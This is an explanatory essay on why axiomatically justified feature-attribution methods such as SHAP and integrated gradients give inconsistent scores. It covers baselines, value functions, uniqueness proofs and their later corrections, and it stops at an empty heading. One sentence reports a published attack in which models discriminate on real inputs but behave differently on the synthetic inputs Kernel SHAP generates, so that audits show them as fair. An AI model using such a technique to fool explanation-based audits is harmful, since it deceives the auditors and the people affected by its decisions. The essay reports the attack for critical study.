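# Why axiomatically justified feature-attribution methods can give inconsistent explanations for individual inputs

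## What is a feature attribution, and in what ways can one be inconsistent?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs to a machine-learning model. People use attributions to find out why a bank's software turned down an applicant, or which pixels led an image classifier to its label. The two best-known families are SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit, to predictions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the input being explained. Supporters defend both with axioms, which are conditions that a fair division of credit should meet, and with theorems showing that only one method meets a given set of axioms. Yet the two can give different scores for the same prediction, and the scores from either one can change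 when an analyst changes a setting.

### A model, an input and a list of scores

Here, a model is a function that takes a fixed number of features, each coded as a number, and returns one number. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. Ana gets 0.55, while an average applicant would get 0.70. An attribution for Ana might assign −0.12 to income, −0.06 to debt and +0.03 to years in her job. These scores sum to −0.15, exactly the difference between Ana's probability and the average applicant's. Researchers call this property completeness, and it lets Ana read each score as that feature's contribution to the difference.

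*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a list of this kind for a passenger on the Titanic. The model gave her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female raised her chance most, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to one real number per feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, also includes a baseline in its definition, meaning the reference input with which the method compares the explained one. For Ana, the baseline was the average applicant. The calculation still involves a baseline when the definition omits it. Even the simplest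 attribution for a linear model, each coefficient times the feature's value, implicitly compares that value with zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

### Gradients, baselines and missing features

The gradient seems to need no baseline. It measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using it to explain individual classifications in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability of the class, and the size shows how strongly.

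The gradient's weakness is that it describes the function only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad, so its spending is amount times price times exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These attributions total 130.5, but spending rose by only 86, so a firm that used them to hold its departments to account would blame them for an extra 44.5 that nobody spent.

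The gradient can also be zero for a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable that equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2.

SHAP and integrated gradients fix this by accounting for the whole distance from a baseline. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP starts with every feature missing, adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

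Averaging over the orders in which features become known can reveal contributions that hiding one feature at a time misses. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with a function that returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1, when both are 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so each wrongly looks irrelevant. If both are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 3/4. Whichever input becomes known first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and the other then adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/8.

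A model that takes three numbers will not run on two, so that calculation requires choosing what to put in place of a missing feature. For Ana's income, it could be the average income, the incomes of applicants drawn at random, or the incomes of applicants whose debt and job history resemble hers. The value function is the rule that determines what the model's output is taken to be when only some features are known.

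### One prediction or many, the model or the world

Ana's scores are a local explanation, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global explanation ranks the features over a whole dataset, and for a linear model the coefficients can serve as one. A global explanation may not match the local ones. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others. Their local explanations showed that setosa flowers fell outside the class because their petals were smaller than versicolor's, and virginica flowers because theirs were larger. Opposite effects like these can cancel when the two groups are pooled. Similarly, a bank may correctly report that income matters most across all its customers, even if Ana was refused her loan because of her debt.

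Scores can also describe the model, or people can read them as a description of the world that the model predicts. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the first goal model audit and the second scientific inference, and complain that interpretability research often conflates them.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley scores in two experiments, one about explaining the model and one about explaining the data. The marginal version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and for the linear models in these experiments it credits only features that appear in the formula. The conditional version fills in missing features to fit the known ones, and it spreads credit over correlated features whether or not they appear in the formula.

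To test which scores better reflect the model, they predicted loan defaults using data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by score and reset up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when they used marginal scores than when they used conditional scores. To test which scores better reflect the world, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did.

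So neither version was better overall, which was the point of the comparison. But *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that lending is a particularly poor example for the marginal version, given the context of use. The objection has some merit, because the test changes one number and holds the rest fixed, while a person who pays off a debt will usually have less in savings afterwards.

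### Where the methods came from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to judge what a player in a cooperative game can expect. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that firms could read Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to assign joint costs to departments. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* covers a standard case, sharing the cost of a runway among users of different sizes. It lists natural properties for dividing the cost and shows that they lead only to the Shapley value.

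Machine learning researchers took up the idea around 2010. General methods from 2008 had hidden one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced them with the Shapley value and a sampling scheme that made it practical to compute. A year later, Sun and Sundararajan brought over the rest of the cost-sharing toolkit. Their completeness condition is the economists' requirement that the shares add up to the total cost. Integrated gradients followed in 2017 and also has a precursor in economics, a cost-sharing rule due to Aumann and Shapley. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought six existing attribution methods under one uniqueness result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which also gave SHAP its name.

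The axioms appealed to these researchers because there are no known correct attributions to check a method against. Nobody can look up how much income truly contributed to Ana's 0.55, for example. One could test a method by altering the pixels it scores highest and checking whether the classifier's confidence drops. But the altered picture may resemble nothing in the training data, and the confidence may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish problems caused by the altered data from those caused by a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. Axioms avoid this difficulty because one can argue for them before computing any scores. If exactly one method satisfies them, the argument also settles which method to use, which is why Sun and Sundararajan call a uniqueness result very desirable.

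Shubik was more guarded about his own proposal. He held that no accounting scheme can serve every purpose, and that analysts should pay far more attention to how they set up the game before they apply any solution to it. His warning applies even more strongly to feature attribution, where an analyst has to choose a baseline, such as an income of zero or an all-black image. Cost sharing already has a meaningful baseline of zero demand, where nobody ordered anything. The bank has no record of what its model predicts for an Ana without an income, so someone has to make up that number before the axioms can apply.

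### Five kinds of inconsistency

People who call attributions inconsistent may have any of five things in mind.

1. Two methods can disagree about the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), which could be a bank that lends the smaller of what an applicant's income supports and what the collateral supports. With 1 for income, 3 for collateral and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients credits income with the whole loan of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. The paper concedes that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

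2. One method can disagree with itself under another setting. Chen, Covert and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man, with a baseline of all zeros. If the data code male as 0, his gender scores 0, and if they code male as 1, it scores −10, although the model and the man are the same.

3. Nearly identical inputs can get very different scores. If a bank counts income in full up to 1 unit and ignores the rest, the gradient is 1 for an applicant with 0.99 and 0 for an applicant with 1.01.

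4. Equally good models can yield different scores for the same person. Suppose the income on the application form and the income on the payslip have matched for every past applicant. A model that uses only the form and a model that uses only the payslip then make the same predictions and put the credit in different places. Sundararajan and colleagues have an axiom that gives identical scores to models with identical outputs on all inputs, but it does not apply here, because these two models would part ways on the first applicant whose papers did not match.

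5. The scores can fail to match what the model does when a feature changes. Take the bank that ignores income above 1 unit, an applicant with 2 units, and a baseline of zero. Completeness forces any method that satisfies it to give income a score of 1, yet the applicant could lose half that income and the output would not move.

None of these examples contains an arithmetic error. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* about the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). They regard both results as valid because each compares the input with a different baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues similarly defend using both marginal and conditional scores. They note that correlated features already make the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression somewhat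 arbitrary, so the difficulty is not unique to Shapley values.

This defence works well where the conflict comes from a setting, because reporting the baseline next to the scores removes the contradiction. It is much weaker for the applicant with 2 units of income, who can know the baseline, accept every axiom and check the sum, and still be wrong about what would happen if she earned less.

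## Which axioms lead to Shapley values and to integrated gradients?

Shapley's theorem is about games, so an analyst first has to turn Ana's prediction into one. The players are her three features. A coalition is any set of features that the analyst treats as known, and the value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. Suppose the bank's analyst has chosen a way to fill in missing features and gets these outputs:

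| Known features | Output v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.70 |
| income | 0.62 |
| debt | 0.68 |
| job | 0.73 |
| income and debt | 0.52 |
| income and job | 0.65 |
| debt and job | 0.71 |
| all three | 0.55 |

### The Shapley value and its four axioms

In a game with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last factor is the marginal contribution of i, the change in output when i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of the n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

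Ana's income comes first in a third of the orders, where it lowers the output by 0.08. It comes last in another third, where it lowers the output by 0.16. In a sixth of the orders it comes second, after debt, and lowers the output by 0.16. In the remaining sixth it comes second, after her job, and lowers the output by 0.08. The average change over all the orders is −0.12, which is income's score in Ana's list.

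The classical theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output with all features known minus the output with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. (Linearity extends this to multiples, such as a model that returns twice the output.)

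The proof that only one method satisfies the axioms starts by breaking the game into a sum of simple games. A simple game has a fixed value when every member of one coalition is present and a value of zero otherwise. For Ana, income alone changes the output by −0.08, debt alone by −0.02 and job alone by +0.03. Income and debt together change it by −0.18. Their separate effects account for −0.10, so the remaining −0.08 goes to a simple game in which both must be present. The other coalitions of two or more features leave no remainder. An analyst can break up any game this way by working from small coalitions to large ones and assigning each coalition its value minus the amounts already assigned to the smaller coalitions inside it.

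The axioms then determine the scores in each simple game. In the one worth −0.08, Ana's job changes nothing, so by the dummy axiom it gets zero. Income and debt are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by completeness those scores are −0.04 each. By additivity, each feature's total score is the sum of its scores in the simple games. Income gets −0.08 − 0.04 = −0.12, debt gets −0.02 − 0.04 = −0.06, and job gets +0.03. The axioms determine every score, so at most one method can satisfy them. The Shapley formula satisfies them, so it is the only method that does.

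The breakdown also shows that a third of income's −0.12 is a half share of a penalty for having low income and high debt together. The final scores alone don't show this, because a model with no such penalty could produce the same three scores.

### From games to predictions

Lundberg and Lee applied the theorem to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations that add a starting value and one number for each feature present. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, has this form. They required three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness gives zero to a feature absent from the input. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

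Lundberg and Lee use consistency in place of additivity. They rely on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, who derived the Shapley value from a similar condition.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses consistency to argue against Saabas values, an older method that credits each feature at the point where a decision tree splits on it. Suppose a tree gives 1 point to applicants who have both high income and low debt, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently. The average score is 0.25. If the tree splits on income first, an applicant who meets both conditions gets 0.25 for income and 0.50 for debt. Now suppose a new tree adds a bonus of 0.2 for low debt and splits on debt first. The average score is 0.35, and the same applicant gets 0.35 for debt and 0.50 for income. Debt's Saabas value has fallen even though the new tree gives more points for low debt. Its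 Shapley value rises from 0.375 to 0.475. Consistency is therefore useful when comparing two versions of a model.

Young's theorem also requires symmetry. The three properties as worded do not make this condition redundant, although Lundberg and Lee call it redundant in their setting. For example, a method that always adds income first, debt second and job last gives Ana scores of −0.08, −0.10 and +0.03. These sum to −0.15, and each is a single marginal contribution, so a feature's score cannot fall when its marginal contributions rise. The method therefore has all three properties but is not the Shapley value. Adding symmetry as an explicit condition rules it out.

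LIME fits its linear model by weighted regression, with weights chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee used their result to work out which weights make the regression return Shapley values. With M features, a coalition of size s gets the weight (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)), where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the fit must match the model's output for both, which guarantees completeness.

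### Integrated gradients

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the change in feature i from the baseline to the input.

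In the example of the firm that buys a good abroad, spending rose by 86. The amount bought rose by 1, and price times exchange rate averages about 8.6 along the line, so integrated gradients attributes about 8.6 to the amount. The same calculation attributes 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, and the three attributions sum to the full increase of 86.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input x and at the baseline x′. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(t) be the model's output a fraction t of the way along the straight line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the integrated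 gradient of each feature, so these add up to the same difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms that they thought every attribution method should satisfy. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient does not satisfy this axiom. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they give the same output for every input.

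DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from the baseline back through a network layer by layer, fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that both compute max(x₁ − 1 − x₂, 0) for nonnegative inputs. The first computes it directly, while the second computes max(max(x₁ − 1, 0) − x₂, 0). At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both return 1. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Training could produce either network, and it would be odd for the explanation to depend on which.

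These two axioms do not single out one method, so Sundararajan and colleagues added completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and a version of symmetry. Under their version, two features must get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

### Paths from the baseline to the input

An analyst could replace the straight line with another route and still score each feature by adding up its slope times its movement. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) draw the routes for the product x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area of the unit square under the route, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature 1/2. A route that raises x₁ first and then x₂ follows the bottom and right edges, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. If the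 analyst fills in missing features from a single baseline, the Shapley value is a feature's average score over all the routes that change one feature at a time. Here that is also 1/2 for each feature.

Economists had already studied such routes as ways to share costs. The straight-line route gives the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that every cost-sharing method that satisfies completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom is an average of the methods given by routes along which no demand decreases.

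Integrated gradients and Shapley values can therefore agree. Sun and Sundararajan showed that they do exactly when the function is a sum of terms that are each either a function of a single feature or a product in which no feature has a power above one. The firm's spending is such a product, so Shapley values also give 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

The two methods can give different attributions when the function includes higher powers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) considers x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value splits the output equally, while integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of it to x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive given the function's structure, but it has a rationale, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

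### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan wrote that they suspected Friedman's theorem would carry over from costs to attributions. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues stated as a proposition that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They gave no proof of their own, but argued that the cost and attribution problems are mathematically the same once the baseline is zero.

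*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the proposition is false if "path methods" has Friedman's meaning. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction holds for a model, where more debt can lower the output and scores can be negative. Without these restrictions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For x₁x₂, one such path goes once counterclockwise around the unit square from (0, 0), then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). The loop lowers x₁'s score by 1 and raises x₂'s by 1, so the final scores are −1/2 and 3/2. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁'s score is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

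Lundstrom and colleagues call the missing condition non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. With this condition added, Friedman's result carries over to smooth models. The proof adds a steep enough linear function to the model to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. The theorem also extends to common neural networks wherever the scores exist. Sun and Sundararajan had included a very similar condition among their axioms in 2011, but the 2017 list left it out.

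The second claim of 2017 was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a gap in this claim too. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features share both a value and a baseline value. Their counterexample follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, so it never breaks the axiom. They admit that it is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. But the axiom will seldom apply to data like Ana's, where two features rarely share a value, let alone are interchangeable in the model. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats the original claim, while pointing out that other paths can preserve symmetry for a particular function.

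Lerma and Lucas also tightened the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase satisfies both conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient would be 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires. The repaired proof requires the function to have limited steepness and to be differentiable at almost every point on the line of integration. Common networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined there.

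Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then gave four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients:

| Conditions | What the new condition requires |
|---|---|
| a single path that never doubles back, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Converting a feature's units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores. |
| completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. |
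| completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If the output always rises at least as steeply with one feature as with another, the first gets at least as high a score per unit of change. This also holds across two models. |
| a fixed split for products of powers, continuity | Exponents determine the split, and scores for ever closer polynomial approximations approach the model's own. |

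The first set closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. A change of units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones, so the path must have the same shape for every such pair. However, this set covers only methods that use a single path, so it excludes the Shapley value by assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues had conceded that averages over several paths can satisfy all their axioms. They objected to the Shapley value mostly on practical grounds. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000 factorial different orders.

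The second set of axioms does allow a comparison of the two methods on equal terms. The Shapley value with a single baseline satisfies every axiom in it except proportionality. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, in proportion to 1 and 3, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. The choice between them therefore depends on proportionality, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit makes more sense at first glance for sharing costs than for explaining models. If x₁ and x₂ are dollars from two investors, only the total matters, and each dollar should earn the same return. It is harder to justify this rule for two features of a loan application.

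### One answer for each game

All these theorems assume the analyst has already chosen the game, or the function and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee state theirs "for a given simplified input mapping", their term for the rule that fills in missing features.

A second analyst at Ana's bank might assume that people with low incomes also tend to have high debts, and so put the output for income alone at 0.56 instead of 0.62. If the other seven outputs stay the same, the Shapley values become −0.14 for income, −0.05 for debt and +0.04 for job. These scores also sum to −0.15, and they are the only ones that satisfy the four axioms for this second game. The axioms determine the scores for a given game, but not which of the two games describes Ana's case. Similarly, the axioms for integrated gradients don't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey list the path as a further choice, since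 an analyst can change it and keep the same baseline.

### Do explanations need these axioms?

For payments, additivity means that partners who share the profits from two separate projects should each receive the same amount whether their accountant divides each profit or the total. Sun and Sundararajan argue similarly for attribution that when a system is a sum of processes, an analyst should be able to explain each one separately. A random forest fits this description well because it averages the outputs of many decision trees.

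Most models are not sums in this sense, and in 2020 Kumar and colleagues contested applying the axiom to models. One difficulty is that any function can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The product x₁x₂ equals a quarter of (x₁ + x₂)² minus a quarter of (x₁ − x₂)². By linearity, its scores must equal the difference between the scores of those two parts, even if the model computes neither part. The simple games in the uniqueness proof are also artificial, since the bank does not run a separate program that deducts 0.08 from applicants with low income and high debt.

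Defenders can reply that deriving the Shapley value does not require additivity. Young's derivation uses consistency instead, so a critic who accepts completeness, symmetry and consistency arrives at the same scores. I find this reply convincing, though limited.

 It helps integrated gradients less, because all four sets of conditions in the table either include linearity or imply it.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* keeps linearity and objects to the other axioms, calling completeness and the dummy axiom "overly restrictive". Its argument splits a smooth model into a linear function and a remainder that comes from the model's curvature. For the linear part, the axioms require each feature's score to be its slope times its distance from the baseline. Methods can differ only in how they score the remainder, and those differences stay below a fixed bound if small changes to a model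 cause only small changes in its scores. All methods that meet this condition resemble the gradient multiplied by the input, and may share its known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

However, the bound grows with the number of features and the model's curvature, so it rules out very little for large, strongly curved networks. It is tight only for nearly linear models, where users would want the methods to agree.

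The paper's alternative begins with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The analyst decides how to score these, then builds other models by adding boxes together. In the simplest version, with two features, the score for income is the model's average output at that income over all values of the other feature. One drawback is that a feature the model ignores gets the model's overall average instead of zero. The analyst also has to choose how to weight the possible inputs for each feature, much as SHAP users must choose a value function.

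Defenders of the axioms can accept that different users need different lists. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and note that economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. On this view, users should pick the axioms that fit their purpose.

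Some axioms can't be combined, however. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves this for completeness and a local dummy axiom, a pair Ana might well want. The local axiom gives a feature zero if changing it slightly, anywhere near her own values, makes no difference to the output. Take a model that returns 1 when x₁ is at least 0 and otherwise returns 0, with a baseline of −1 and an input of 5. Small changes near the input don't affect the output, so the local axiom gives every feature zero. But the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. No method can satisfy both axioms, so a user who insists on the local one has to give up SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy completeness.

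## How does a Shapley explanation depend on what counts as a missing feature?

Ana's two analysts disagreed about one number, the model's output when only her income is known, and this changed all three of her scores. That number depends on how an analyst fills in her debt and job history, and researchers disagree about the right way to do this.

### Three value functions

Let x be the input being explained, and let x_S be its values for the known features S. Let R be the features outside S, and let X be an input drawn at random from the data.

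- The single-baseline value function takes the missing values from one reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).
- The marginal value function draws them from the data without regard to the known values and averages the outputs, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
- The conditional value function averages only over inputs that share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Under the three rules, Ana's missing values could come from the average applicant, from applicants drawn at random, or from applicants who share her known values. The second analyst, who expected people with low incomes to have high debts, was following the third rule. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

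Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) worked out how the three relate in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A marginal score is the average of the single-baseline scores computed with each data point as the baseline. If the features are statistically independent, marginal and conditional scores are equal, because the known values carry no information about the missing ones. The scores usually differ when features are dependent, which Sundararajan and Najmi describe as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

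Even "marginal" can mean two things, because an analyst can draw all the missing features together from one past applicant or draw each from a different applicant. For example, suppose a model outputs the product x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. Drawing the features together gives an average output of 1/2 and a score of 1/4 for each feature, while drawing them separately gives an average output of 1/4 and a score of 3/8 for each.

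In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional value function. Because they found that function hard to estimate, they assumed independent features, so their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, computes marginal scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found the same mismatch between the stated and the estimated value function in one other method, the Shapley sampling values of Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

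### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of the conflict. Two features are always equal: both are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it never uses x₂. The input to be explained is (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
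|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal rule then draws x₁ independently of x₂, so the output averages 1/2. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1.

In the marginal game, x₁ raises the output by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never changes it, so the scores are (1/2, 0). In the conditional game, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing. The scores are then (1/4, 1/4), so x₂ gets the same score as x₁ even though the model does not use x₂. A single baseline of (0, 0) would give scores of (1, 0).

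The conditional result does not violate the dummy axiom, as Janzing and colleagues explain. The axiom assigns zero to a feature that never changes the value function, but in the conditional game, including x₂ changes it from 1/2 to 1. Most people want the axiom to assign zero to any feature that does not appear in the model's formula. That would be a condition on f, whereas Shapley's theorem applies only to the value function.

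Symmetry has the same gap, even with independent features. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and each feature is 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in 10%, the scores at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9, although the two features are interchangeable in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with it, because the rarer value is further from its mean and so raises the output further above average. I think they are right, provided the reader knows that the scores measure distance from an average.

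With a single baseline, the axioms do hold for the model itself. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that this version is the only one that satisfies the four classical axioms and two more. One is affine scale invariance, the earlier condition about changes of units. The other requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its score. The theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, which they treat as useful flexibility. For instance, a baseline with the same age as Ana keeps age out of an explanation meant to tell her what she could change.

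### Running the model on impossible inputs

Computing the marginal scores above requires running the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs. This is harmless when the model is x₁, but another model could return 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), 1 at (1, 1), and 9 at (1, 0). It matches x₁ on every input that occurs, yet its marginal scores at (1, 1) are 2.5 and −2, because the average taken when only x₁ is known includes the 9. The conditional scores are still 1/4 each.

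Replacing missing features with values from other records can easily produce unrealistic inputs. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) give a census example in which a person whose marital status is "never married" gets the relationship "husband" from someone else's record. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two, so replacing only the third almost always breaks that equation. Nothing in training makes the model behave sensibly on such inputs, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation of an ordinary input.

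A dishonest developer can also exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting scores made the models look fair.

### Crediting features the model ignores

Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but they can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model trained to predict how far the disease would progress within a year. The model used only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional scores gave credit to the other seven as well. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

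Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model that predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it got conditional credit because it correlates with features that were. They suggested that an auditor could use this to discover that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature the developers had removed, although they noted that a simple correlation analysis can find stand-ins too.

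Conditional scores can even have the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model 100x₁ + x₂ and data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising x₂ always raises the output, yet the score for x₂ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). In these data, x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1, so learning that x₂ is 0 raises the expected output, because x₁ has a much larger coefficient.

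The conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Suppose no past applicant shares Ana's exact income, debt or years in the job. Once any one of these is known, Ana is the only match, and the value function becomes 0.55. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole −0.15, so each averages −0.05, regardless of how the model uses it. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had the same effect, making all ten features' scores identical. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose.

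Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the scores, even if the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips coded as 0 or 1, the model returns their product, and both are 1. A and B each get a score of 3/8. If the analyst adds C, a copy of B, A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, and their combined 1/3 is less than the 3/8 B had alone. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature because only one included its duplicate.

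### True to the model or true to the data

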